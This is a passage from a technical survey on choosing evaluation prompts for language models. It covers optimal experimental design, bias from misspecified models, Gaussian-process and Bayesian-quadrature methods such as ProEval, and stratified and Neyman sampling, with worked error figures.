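so a 95% interval extends about 31 percentage points either way. A simple random sample of 500 prompts, in which single scores have the same standard deviation of 0.5, estimates the overall mean with a standard error of 0.5/√500 ≈ 0.022, or about 4.4 points either way at 95%. Predicting the worst input is harder by a factor of √50, about seven. Making that prediction as precise as the estimate of the mean would take 50 times as many prompts, or 25,000.

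By the same formula, a suite of 400 prompts with σ = 0.5 keeps the worst-input standard deviation within 5 points only if the number of features, d, is at most four. No choice of prompts can raise this limit, because the theorem gives the minimum worst-input standard deviation over all designs.

### Algorithms

A common way to find the best weights is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a design by repeatedly shifting budget towards one prompt. According to *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), Valerii Fedorov published the version for D-optimal design in 1972. It works as follows:

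1. Start with equal weights on all N prompts in the pool.
2. Compute v(x) for every prompt and find the largest value, g.
3. Multiply all weights by 1 − γ and add γ to the weight of the prompt with the largest value, where γ = (g − d) / (d(g − 1)). This γ increases the determinant as much as any shift towards that prompt can.
4. Stop when g is close enough to d, and otherwise return to step 2.

A variant can also take weight away from prompts that turned out to be poor choices. *Conditional Gradient Methods* gives a bound on the number of steps this variant needs. For 50 features and a pool of a million prompts, about 3,600 steps are enough to bring the determinant within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 of its maximum. With 50 features, a gap of that size loses no more precision than running 2% fewer prompts would. A pool of a billion would add only about 80 steps, though each step would take much longer.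 *Improvements on removing non-optimal support points in D-optimum design algorithms* (2007) derives a test for prompts that cannot be part of the optimal design, so the algorithm can drop them permanently as it runs.

The resulting weights rarely correspond to whole numbers of prompts. For example, a weight of 0.0013 in a suite of 500 prompts means 0.65 of a prompt. Finding the best suite of whole prompts is much harder than finding the best weights. For D-optimality it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *On proportional volume sampling for experimental design in general spaces* (2020) cites a proof that even getting arbitrarily close to the best suite is NP-hard.

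Fedorov's exchange algorithm chooses prompts directly, without using weights. It starts with any n prompts, tries swapping each of them for each prompt outside the suite, makes the swap that increases the determinant most, and repeats until no swap increases it. The result can depend on the starting suite, so users normally run the algorithm from several.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead compute the weights first and then turn them into a suite by repeated swaps. They prove that if n is at least 5d/ε², for some ε of at most 1/3, the result is within a factor of 1 + 8ε of the best suite. The guarantee covers the A, D, E, I and G criteria. For 50 features, the guarantee requires at least 2,250 prompts, and at that size the factor is still 3.7. They did not try to improve the constants, and in their experiments the algorithm could handle suites with only 1.2 prompts per feature.

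Guarantees are stronger for A- and D-optimality. *Experimental Design Using Interlacing Polynomials* (2024) describes a method by Nikolov, Singh and Tantipongpipat that draws whole suites at random, favouring those with a large determinant. With n prompts and d features, the method comes within a factor of n/(n − d + 1) of the optimum, which is 1.11 for 500 prompts and 50 features.

An evaluator can check the finished suite directly instead of relying on these guarantees. Computing φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x) for every prompt in the pool takes little time, and comparing the largest value with d/n shows how much the rounding has lost. The same calculation works for a request that arrives after deployment. If its value is far above the largest in the pool, the worst-case figure does not apply to it.

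### Yes-or-no scores

Many graders only report whether the model failed. Such a score has variance f(x)(1 − f(x)), which is 0.25 when f(x) = 0.5 and about 0.01 when f(x) = 0.01, so the assumption of equal noise is wrong. The worst-case figure still holds because this variance never exceeds 1/4. As long as f is linear, the prediction variance of ordinary least squares is therefore at most φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)/4, whatever the model answers. The 0.16 in the example is the square root of this limit for 50 features and 500 prompts.

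A linear model can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Statisticians often avoid this with a logistic model,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(x)·β)),

whose information matrix is the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x))φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the suite. A prompt on which the model fails half the time now counts about 25 times as much as one on which it fails once in a hundred runs. But f(x) depends on β, so the evaluator would have to know the coefficients to find the best suite for estimating them.

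The weights in this matrix describe the precision of φ(x)·β, the log-odds of failure. When the failure probability f(x) is near 0, a large error in the log-odds produces only a small error in the probability. An evaluator who cares about probabilities should therefore multiply φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x) by the square of f(x)(1 − f(x)) before taking its maximum or average. This factor again depends on the unknown f(x).

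One option is to guess β, for example from the results of an earlier version of the model, and optimise the design for that guess. Another is to average over the unknown probabilities. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that ask a person which of several images they prefer. It replaces each unknown choice probability with its average under an uninformative prior. For a choice between two images, that average is one half. The equivalent for prompts is to assume that every prompt has the same failure probability. The factor f(x)(1 − f(x)) is then constant, so D-optimality gives the same design as in the linear model.

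The evaluator can also choose prompts one at a time, updating the estimate of β after each answer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that a test question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, so weak and strong models get different questions. With adaptive choice, unlike the linear design, the evaluator can't fix the suite in advance or run all the prompts at once.

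### Choosing which models to evaluate

Researchers have used these criteria to make several decisions about language models. For example, *Experimental Design for Active Transductive Inference in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a greedy version of G-optimality to choose which examples people should label for use in a model's prompt.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used I-optimality to decide which models to evaluate. To estimate the benchmark score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of computation for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, they fitted a four-parameter S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of models' scores. Testing thousands of models on every benchmark is expensive, so they looked for a subset of the models that would give nearly the same curve.

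Because the curve is not linear in its parameters, Zhang and colleagues used a standard approximation, in which a model's feature vector consists of the curve's four derivatives with respect to its parameters, at that model's amount of computation. These derivatives depend on the unknown parameters, so the method first fits a provisional curve to a few models from the ends and the middle of the range. It then adds models one at a time, each time picking the one with the largest gain per unit of model size. The gain combines the reduction in the curve's average prediction variance with a bonus for spreading the chosen models evenly over the range.

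Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves on models from one period and tested them on models from the next, using six benchmarks. The error fell quickly as the budget grew, then levelled off at between 20% and 50% of the budget needed to test every model. On GPQA and MuSR, two benchmarks that test reasoning, 5% was enough to produce nearly the same curve as testing every model.

These results compare the chosen subset with the full set of models. They show that a fifth of the budget can be enough, but a random subset using the same budget might have done almost as well. The problem was also easier than prompt selection, because it had four parameters and only one input, the amount of computation, whereas prompts differ in many ways at once.

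### Choosing test questions with other models' answers

Two studies from 2026 use optimal design to choose questions. Both are based on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Each question has a difficulty and a vector that describes which abilities it requires, and each language model has a vector of abilities. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the two vectors and the difficulty. The question's vector corresponds to φ(x), and the language model's vector to β.

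Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each round, they learned the question vectors from 55 models and tested the method on the other ten. For each test model, an adaptive form of I-optimality picked the question that would most reduce the average prediction variance over the target questions. After only 16 questions, the method predicted the models' scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7%. Dividing each question's benefit by its expected length in tokens reduced the number of tokens needed to reach 7% error from 141,000 to 22,000.

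She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested D-optimal selection on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers repeatedly run a benchmark of 519 questions as they change the system. She and Lin learned the question vectors from 287 runs and tried to reproduce the full score of 287 later runs from a subset of the questions. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

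| Questions run | Random sample | D-optimal, several abilities | Most informative, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 2.81 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.03 | 1.37 |

The D-optimal method had the lowest error at every budget, but it differed from random sampling in how it estimated accuracy as well as in how it chose questions. For the random sample, She and Lin reported the share of correct answers. For the other two methods, they used the fitted model to predict the answers to all the questions they had not run, which brings in information from the earlier runs. Using the same kind of prediction with random questions might have closed part of the gap. The single-ability version also used these predictions and was still worse than random sampling at 50 questions, so picking informative questions does not help if the assumed model is too crude.

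Choosing informative questions can also improve rankings. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) ranked language models using 1,000 questions chosen for how informative they were. The resulting rankings were closer to those of human voters than rankings from random subsets of similar size.

In both 2026 studies, the design works with few answers from the model under test because it also uses a great many graded answers from other models or earlier versions. An evaluator with a pool of logged prompts usually has no such grades, so the features have to come from the prompts themselves.

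### Choosing prompts by their text

The closest test of that case is Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. They pooled 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, embedded the text of each together with its reference answer, and tried to reproduce the average scores of 18 language models from 70 to 200 prompts. Among the methods they compared were three that add prompts greedily to maximise the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the selected prompts. When the suite has fewer prompts than the embedding has coordinates, this is practically the same as D-optimality with a very small λ. The three methods differ in how they measure similarity. The average relative errors in the models' overall scores were:

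| Selection | 80 prompts | 120 prompts | 160 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Determinant, centred embeddings | 7.7% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Determinant, cosine similarity | 12.9% | 11.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Determinant, raw dot product | 23.8% | 22.9% | 17.8% | 18.6% |

The method beat random selection when Yao and colleagues subtracted the average embedding from every prompt before computing similarities, but did worse than random selection without this step. Even with it, when they computed the error separately for five areas, such as coding and mathematics, the error was higher than random selection's at 80 prompts (26.6% against 21.3%) and slightly lower at 200 (15.9% against 17.4%). They suggest that the weaker versions took too many prompts from a single benchmark. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, also found that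 the determinant worked less well for choosing whole benchmarks than criteria that reward a selection for predicting all the others.

But neither result is a fair test of optimal design. Yao and colleagues estimated each benchmark's score as the plain average over the selected prompts. A D-optimal suite favours prompts with extreme features, like the shortest and longest prompts in the one-feature example, so their average score may differ from the pool's. The theory is about predictions from a fitted linear model, which Yao and colleagues did not fit. They also measured errors in average scores, while the theorem is about the worst-predicted input.

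No published experiment appears to have selected prompts by D- or G-optimality from features of their text, fitted the linear model to the scores and measured the largest error in its predictions of f(x) across a pool of deployment prompts. Such an experiment would require many runs, because the researchers would need to know f(x) well for every prompt they check. If the model being evaluated fails about half the time on a prompt, measuring f(x) with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 runs, so a pool of 1,000 such prompts would take 100,000.

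## What if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong?

The variances in the last section are correct only if f is linear in the features. Suppose the only feature is prompt length, on the scale from −1 to 1, and the true failure rate is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x².

The model fails on 10% of medium-length prompts and on 90% of the shortest and longest. The D- and G-optimal design for a straight line puts half the suite at each end. The measured failure rate is about 90% at both ends, so the fitted line is flat and predicts 90% in the middle, where the true rate is 10%. With 400 prompts, the formula gives this prediction a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%, although the prediction is 80 points too high. If lengths are spread evenly over the pool, the model's overall failure rate is 36.7%, but the fitted line predicts 90%.

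The scores don't show the mistake, because a line fitted to two lengths passes exactly through the average score at each, leaving no gap between the line and the averages to inspect. Running more prompts at the same two lengths only narrows the interval around 0.9.

A suite with evenly spread lengths also gives a flat line, this time at 0.367. The line is off by 27 points in the middle and 53 at the ends. But its average is right, and a plot of the scores against length would show the curve.

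### Bias against variance

In 1959, the statisticians George Box and Norman Draper studied how designs for a low-order polynomial perform when the true curve is a polynomial of higher order. The mean squared error of a prediction is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a larger suite reduces only the variance. In 1975, Peter Huber derived designs for fitting a straight line that minimise the largest error over a class of alternative curves.

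*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) works through a straight-line example with 40 equally spaced lengths. The true curve may depart from its best-fitting line in any way, provided the sum of the squared departures stays within a fixed limit. The first and last rows below are from Wiens, and the middle row follows from the same formulas. Variance is in multiples of σ²/n. Bias is in multiples of the total squared departure, and no design can bring it below 1.

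| Design | Total variance | Largest total squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Half the suite at each end | 54 | 20 |
| Half the suite at the ends, half spread evenly | 61 | 5.75 |
| Whole suite spread evenly | 80 | 1 |

The two-ended design has a third less variance than the even one, but its squared bias can be 20 times as large if the departure from the assumed model is concentrated at the two lengths it uses. For the smooth curve 0.1 + 0.8x², the ratio is about six. The worst-case ratio is half the number of lengths, so it grows as the grid gets finer. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) explains that on a continuous range, the worst case has no limit for a design that puts some of its budget on isolated points.

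Wiens proves that an evaluator can get the lowest variance for any limit on the bias by minimising a weighted sum of the two. The right weight depends on how far the true behaviour might depart from the line, and the evaluator has to guess that distance.

The even design gives equal weight to every point over which the error is summed, which here means every prompt in the logged pool. A suite of 400 cannot include them all, but a simple random sample gives each prompt the same chance of selection. The design that best protects against an unknown misfit is therefore close to simple random sampling, which ignores the prompts' features.

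### Detecting a misfit

A lack-of-fit test uses some of the prompts to check the assumed model. In the length example, the evaluator could move 40 of the 400 prompts to the middle of the range. If the linear model were right, this would raise the largest prediction variance by only about 6%. Under the true curve, the failure rate is 80 percentage points lower in the middle than at the ends. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the test would almost certainly reject the linear model. Smaller departures from the line are much harder to detect. If the failure rate were 90% at the ends and 85% in the middle, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

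With 50 features, it isn't obvious where to put the extra prompts. One option is to draw them at random from the pool and compare their average score with the average prediction. In the length example, 40 random prompts would have an average failure rate of about 37%, give or take 15 points, compared with a prediction of 90%. This check finds errors in the overall mean, but it can miss errors that cancel out across the pool.

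Repeated runs of the same prompt can reveal a different kind of misfit. Of the two earlier assistants, one has a 20% risk of failing on every unusual request, and the other always fails on the same fifth of them. A linear model with one feature per group predicts 20% for every unusual request. That is exact for the first assistant, but for the second it is 80 points too low on the requests that always fail and 20 points too high on the rest. If the evaluator runs ten unusual prompts five times each, the second assistant will give the same result all five times on every prompt, while the first has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of doing so. When scores vary more between prompts with the same features than between runs of one prompt, the features are missing something that affects f.

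### How far a small misfit can spread

Even if f is nearly linear everywhere, the fitted predictions can be much further off than the best linear model. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, derive a limit on this from the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. Write

f(x) = φ(x)·β + Δ(x),

where the misfit Δ(x) is never larger than ε in either direction, and leave out noise for now. If the design has weights w, the misfit at the tested prompts z changes the prediction at x by

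Σ w(z) Δ(z) φ(x)ᵀM(w)⁻¹φ(z).

In the worst case, every Δ(z) has size ε and the sign that makes its term positive. The change is then ε times the weighted average of |φ(x)ᵀM(w)⁻¹φ(z)|. An average of absolute values is at most the square root of the average of their squares, so

change ≤ ε √( Σ w(z) (φ(x)ᵀM(w)⁻¹φ(z))² ) = ε √v(x).

The last step works because the weighted sum of φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ is M(w), which cancels one of the two inverses. Under a D-optimal design v(x) is at most d, so the change is at most ε√d. The misfit at x itself can add another ε, which gives

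largest error ≤ ε(1 + √d).

With ε = 0.05 and d = 50, the bound is 0.40. So even when some linear model is accurate to within 5 points everywhere, the fitted model's predictions can be off by 40 points. In the length example, d = 2 and the best straight line, flat at 0.5, is off by at most 0.4, so the bound is 0.97. The actual error was 0.8.

The bound does not depend on n, so a larger suite does not reduce it. Sampling noise adds further error. For 500 prompts and 50 features, the 95% interval for the worst-predicted input extended about 31 points either way, so the bound and the noise together allow an error of 71 points.

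The evaluator also does not know ε, which can be large even when the features look sensible. For example, if two prompts have identical features but the model always fails on one and never on the other, any function of the features is off by at least 0.5 on one of them.

For some feature maps, no method can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues study how to find an option whose value is close to the highest, which here means a prompt with nearly the highest failure rate. They prove that with 1,000 features, some pools require at least 18 trillion tests to get within 2ε of the highest rate, even without noise. In these pools, one prompt can fail much more often than all the rest while f stays within ε of a linear function, so the evaluator has to search for it almost one prompt at a time.

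The factor √d applies to the error on the worst input. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if the tested prompts are sampled at random from P and the error is averaged over P, a misfit of ε adds an error of order ε, regardless of the number of features. A linear model can therefore be useful for typical requests even when its worst-case guarantee is too weak to use.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the linear formula with the assumption that prompts with similar features have similar failure rates. It treats the values of f at any set of prompts as jointly normal. The kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) before any testing. A common choice is

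k(x, x′) = s² exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / 2ℓ² ),

where s is the standard deviation of f at one prompt and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance in feature space. After n tests with noise variance σ², the variance of f(x) is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ.

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested prompts, and kₓ contains those between x and each tested prompt. Testing a prompt reduces the variance at x more when its features are closer to those of x. The linear model with small coefficients is the special case of the Gaussian process with kernel φ(x)ᵀφ(x′).

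In the length example, if ℓ = 0.5 and an evaluator tests both ends so often that noise no longer matters, the variance in the middle is still 96% of its original value. An evaluator who tests the most uncertain prompt next will therefore choose one of medium length and discover the mistake. With ℓ = 5, the same tests reduce the standard deviation in the middle to 3% of its original value. The Gaussian process is then nearly as overconfident as the straight line, so using the flexible model moves the crucial assumption from the formula for f to the kernel.

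Two common selection rules are to test the prompt with the largest variance and to test the prompt that most reduces the average variance over the pool, which is much like I-optimality. Both tend to spread the suite out, because a prompt next to a tested one has little variance left to remove. *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad, 2026) compared such rules on a sphere, which has no edges. The rules chose nearly the same points as farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from all those already chosen.

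Most feature spaces do have edges. A point near an edge has neighbours on only one side, so its variance stays high, and the largest-variance rule picks too many such points. Jarl and colleagues found that this can make the rule worse than a design fixed in advance when the budget is small, and that the problem grows with the number of dimensions. Lowering the score of points near the edge consistently improved results on their test functions, which had two to six dimensions. For prompts, a point near the edge is a request with extreme features, so the largest-variance rule may fill much of the suite with requests that few users send.

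### Bayesian quadrature

An evaluator who wants only the overall mean does not need a precise f(x) at every prompt. Bayesian quadrature uses the Gaussian process to estimate the mean directly. The estimate is the average prediction over the pool, and its variance is

(1/N²) Σ Σ kₙ(x, x′),

where kₙ is the covariance that remains after n tests and the sums run over all pairs of prompts in the pool. The evaluator picks the prompts that reduce this number most. Without noise, it is the square of a kernel-based distance between the weighted suite and the pool, which some coreset methods also minimise.

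How much Bayesian quadrature improves on random sampling depends on how smooth f is and how many features it has. *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* (Kanagawa and Hennig, 2019) gives the usual rate. If f has s derivatives and d features, the error with n prompts shrinks like n^(−s/d), compared with n^(−1/2) for random sampling. With 50 features, f would need more than 25 derivatives for Bayesian quadrature to have the faster rate. With ten features and two derivatives, halving the error takes 32 times as many prompts, compared with four times for random sampling. These rates assume noiseless scores and describe what happens as n grows, so they don't rule out a gain at n = 400 if the kernel suits f.

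*Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (2020) gives conditions under which the estimate still approaches the true mean when the kernel assumes the wrong smoothness. This is reassuring for very large suites, but the stated variance may still be wrong for a small one.

### When the answers can guide the choice

If the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, testing prompts one at a time gives a variance-based rule no advantage over fixing the suite in advance. As in the linear model, the variance formula contains no scores, so the rule picks the same sequence of prompts whether the model passes all of them or fails all of them.

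Choosing tests step by step can still help, because the evaluator can use the scores to improve the kernel, for example if they show that failure rates vary over shorter distances than assumed. In experiments by Jarl and colleagues, adjusting a single length scale after each test changed little, because the same length scale applies everywhere. They got further gains from a method that stretches the feature space where the predicted f changes quickly, which puts more tests there.

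The noise can also differ between prompts, as it does with yes-or-no scores, and the evaluator learns which prompts are noisy only by testing them. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) derives a condition under which repeating an old point is better than trying a new one, and finds that designing as if the noise were constant can worsen predictions. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) fits a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise variance. It chooses new points and repeats from a fixed set of candidates, which is similar to choosing prompts from a pool.

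Evaluators can also gain by stopping early. An evaluator who must decide whether the failure rate is below 5% can stop after 50 prompts if 20 have failed. If the evaluator instead stops when the variance is small enough, and the kernel and noise are fixed, they can calculate the stopping point in advance.

Kanagawa and Hennig cite a more general result. If the set of functions that f might be is symmetric and convex, choosing points adaptively does not improve the worst-case error of the estimated mean. Adaptive choice may help if the set is asymmetric, for example because f cannot be negative. A failure rate that is near zero for most prompts and cannot fall below zero has this asymmetry, but an ordinary Gaussian process cannot represent it.

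### ProEval

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a framework from Google DeepMind, applied Bayesian quadrature to language-model evaluation. They used nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 items, covering mathematics, reasoning, law and safety judgements, and 16 models. A score of 1 means failure. To estimate a model's failure rate, they first built a Gaussian process in one of two ways:

- From other models' scores on the same items. The average score on an item is the starting prediction, and two items have a high covariance if the same models tend to fail on both.
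- From text embeddings of the prompts, either as they are or after training a small network on earlier results.

The method then picks the item that most reduces the variance of the estimated mean. Huang and colleagues note that this rule does not depend on the scores, so an evaluator can select items in batches. The table gives the error in the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, averaged here over the nine benchmarks. The budget was 1% of each benchmark, or about 7 to 20 items.

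| Estimate | Random items | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures in the sample | 6.7 | – |
| Gaussian process, other models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian process, raw embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian process, trained embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |

Most of the improvement from 6.7 to 1.5 points comes from knowing how other models did on the same items, which cuts the error to 2.7 even when the items are chosen at random. Selecting items reduced the error further in that case but increased the average error with either kind of embedding. The results for selected items come from a single run per benchmark, so the differences between the two columns are uncertain.

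The test in *ProEval* most similar to choosing from a pool of logged prompts treats both the benchmark and the model as new and relies on raw embeddings. In this test, the method had a smaller error than random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but it did so badly on the other three that its average error was 7.1 points, slightly more than random sampling's 6.7.

Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to come within one point of the full benchmark score. They count samples until the error first reaches that level, but an evaluator would not know when to stop, because measuring the error requires the full score. When ProEval used scores from other models, one or two items were often enough, so its starting prediction must already have been close.

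The method can fail badly when the model under test differs from the earlier ones. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the estimate from other models' scores was off by 29.8 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate from trained embeddings was off by 48.8 points on SVAMP, another mathematics benchmark, compared with 8.3 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues group models by their results on other benchmarks and give no estimate if fewer than three earlier models behave like the new one. In 78 trials, this rule withheld 17 estimates and lowered the average error from 3.9 to 2.7 points. The rule requires the new model's results on those other benchmarks.

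They also prove an error bound, but it is informative only if there are more earlier models than prompts, and they had 16 models and at least 700 prompts. The bound compares the estimate with the prediction of a correctly specified Gaussian process, so it does not account for the misfit that caused the largest errors.

The Gaussian process also gives a variance for each estimated failure rate. Huang and colleagues used this variance to select items but did not test whether the resulting intervals contain the true rate. They already had the full scores for 140 combinations of model and benchmark, so they could have counted how many of these scores fell inside their 95% intervals without running the models again.

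ProEval has a second selection rule for finding failures, which picks the most uncertain prompts among those where failure seems likely. Its choices therefore depend on earlier scores, unlike those of the rule for the mean. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the items the rule chose using raw embeddings, compared with 17% of random items. On GSM8K the figures were 30% and 7%. These percentages measure how well the search works, not how often the model fails in use.

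### Automated Capability Evaluation

A Gaussian process can also predict results for whole topics. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities, such as integral calculus or graph colouring, and write 8,529 tasks, about 109 for each. In a manual check of 180 tasks, the automatic verification of solutions was right 92% of the time.

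They embedded a short description of each capability in 512 dimensions and compressed the result to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a map. A Gaussian process on this map predicted a model's score for each capability. Half of the capabilities were available for testing, and the rest were held out to check the predictions. They started with two random capabilities and added one at a time, choosing either the one with the largest variance or the one that would most reduce the average variance.

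For the model o3-mini, the two rules lowered the prediction error on the held-out capabilities at a similar pace, but the second lowered the average posterior standard deviation faster. Afkanpour and colleagues count this in its favour. However, the rule chooses capabilities to lower that number, and with a fixed kernel, the standard deviation falls after every test even if the predictions are poor. The comparison included only these two rules, so it doesn't show whether either is better than testing capabilities at random.

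The scores suggest that nearby capabilities may not have similar results. Within algebra, o3-mini scored 97% on abstract algebra but 50% on exponential and logarithmic equations. A kernel that assigns a strong correlation to such neighbours will make the predicted uncertainty too small for both. Afkanpour and colleagues plotted the prediction error and the standard deviation separately, but did not report how many of the 39 held-out scores fell within the predicted intervals.

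## How do stratified and weighted sampling compare?

Linear models and Gaussian processes reduce the number of prompts needed only if their assumptions about f are roughly right. Stratified and weighted sampling also use features to allocate prompts, but they choose individual prompts at random, with probabilities the evaluator sets. Because those probabilities are known, the estimated mean is correct on average even if the features or the guesses about where the model fails are bad, though it may be less precise.

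Stratified sampling draws a simple random sample within each stratum of the pool. Suppose stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of the pool, and its scores have mean μₕ and standard deviation σₕ. If the evaluator runs nₕ of its prompts and their average score is ȳₕ, then

estimate of the overall mean = Σ Wₕȳₕ,

variance of the estimate = Σ Wₕ²σₕ² / nₕ.

Each stratum's weight is its share of the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased even when unusual requests are far more common in the suite than in real traffic. The variance formula leaves out the small correction for sampling without replacement.

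### Variance within and between strata

A score s can differ from the overall mean μ because its stratum differs from the others, or because the prompt differs from the rest of its stratum:

s − μ = (s − μₕ) + (μₕ − μ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the pool produces a cross term, which is zero because s − μₕ averages to zero within each stratum. The variance of a single score is therefore

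Var(s) = Σ Wₕσₕ² + Σ Wₕ(μₕ − μ)²,

the variance within strata plus the variance between them. For the assistant that fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones, the two parts are 0.02491 and 0.00325, so the difference between the strata accounts for about 12% of the total.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the suite as it has of the pool. Putting nₕ = nWₕ into the variance formula gives Σ Wₕσₕ² / n, which is only the within-stratum part. Apart from rounding, proportional allocation is therefore never worse than simple random sampling. With 400 prompts, it lowers the standard error of the overall failure rate from 0.84 to 0.79 percentage points, the same reduction that 52 more random prompts would give.

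The gain is small because most of the variation lies within the strata. Even among unusual requests, four out of five succeed. Finer strata could in principle remove all the variance if each prompt either always fails or never does, because they could separate the two kinds. They would not help if every unusual request has the same 20% chance of failure, because the remaining variation would come from randomness in the model's answers.

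Strata that predict the scores well reduce the required sample size much more. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) grouped search queries by subject and popularity, which explain much of the variation in how relevant the results are. With the same sample size of 2,000 queries, stratification lowered the standard deviation of the relevance measure from 0.184 to 0.096. Simple random sampling would need about 3.7 times as many queries to match that.

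### Dividing the budget

Proportional allocation ignores how much the scores vary within each stratum. One more prompt in stratum h reduces the variance of the overall estimate by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator can gain by moving a prompt between them. At the optimum it is equal everywhere, so

nₕ is proportional to Wₕσₕ.

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The variance becomes (Σ Wₕσₕ)²/n. In the example, σₕ is 0.099 for ordinary requests and 0.4 for unusual ones, so an unusual request is about four times as likely to enter the suite as an ordinary one.

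*Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (2021) points out that rounding an allocation to whole prompts does not always give the best suite. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show that the best suite can be built by starting with one prompt in each stratum and repeatedly adding a prompt to the stratum where Wₕ²σₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)), the exact reduction in variance, is largest. If a prompt in stratum h costs cₕ to run and grade, the best allocation is proportional to Wₕσₕ/√cₕ. A stratum of agent tasks that cost four times as much as other prompts therefore gets half as many prompts, relative to the other strata, as it would if costs were equal.

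An evaluator who cares most about the worst-estimated stratum should instead minimise the largest σₕ²/nₕ. The best allocation makes this equal in all strata, so nₕ is proportional to σₕ², and the size of a stratum no longer matters. For 400 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Allocation | Ordinary prompts | Unusual prompts | Error, overall rate | Error, ordinary | Error, unusual |
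|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 360 | about 40 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| Proportional | 360 | 40 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| Neyman | 276 | 124 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| Equal errors | 23 | 377 | 1.88 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Simple random sampling would need about 670 prompts to match Neyman allocation's error for the overall rate. Equalising the errors across strata cuts the unusual stratum's error to a third, but makes the overall error more than twice that of a simple random sample, because only 23 prompts represent 90% of traffic. If their true failure rate is 1%, there is a 79% chance that none of those 23 prompts fails. Sampling equal numbers from each stratum is a better compromise here, because it reduces the unusual stratum's error almost as much and still estimates the overall rate more precisely than proportional allocation. Another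 compromise is to follow Neyman allocation but set a minimum sample size for every stratum.

Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation only when the standard deviation of the scores differs across strata. A yes-or-no score has a standard deviation of 0.46 at a failure rate of 30% and 0.50 at 50%, so the two allocations are nearly the same for strata with these rates. The allocations differ greatly when the model almost never fails in some strata and often fails in others.

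More strata make the worst-stratum target harder to meet, just as more features do in the linear model. With 400 prompts spread equally over 20 strata, the standard error for each stratum can be as large as 11 points. The evaluator also has to choose which features define the strata.

### The link to optimal design

The linear model gives the same allocations if its features are stratum labels. The information matrix is then diagonal, with entries n₁ to n_H, and the prediction variance for every prompt in stratum h is σ²/nₕ. If the noise is equal across strata, G-optimality therefore gives every stratum the same number of prompts, and c-optimality for the overall mean gives proportional allocation, which is Neyman allocation when the standard deviations are equal. These are the 200–200 and 360–40 suites, respectively, from the earlier comparison of criteria.

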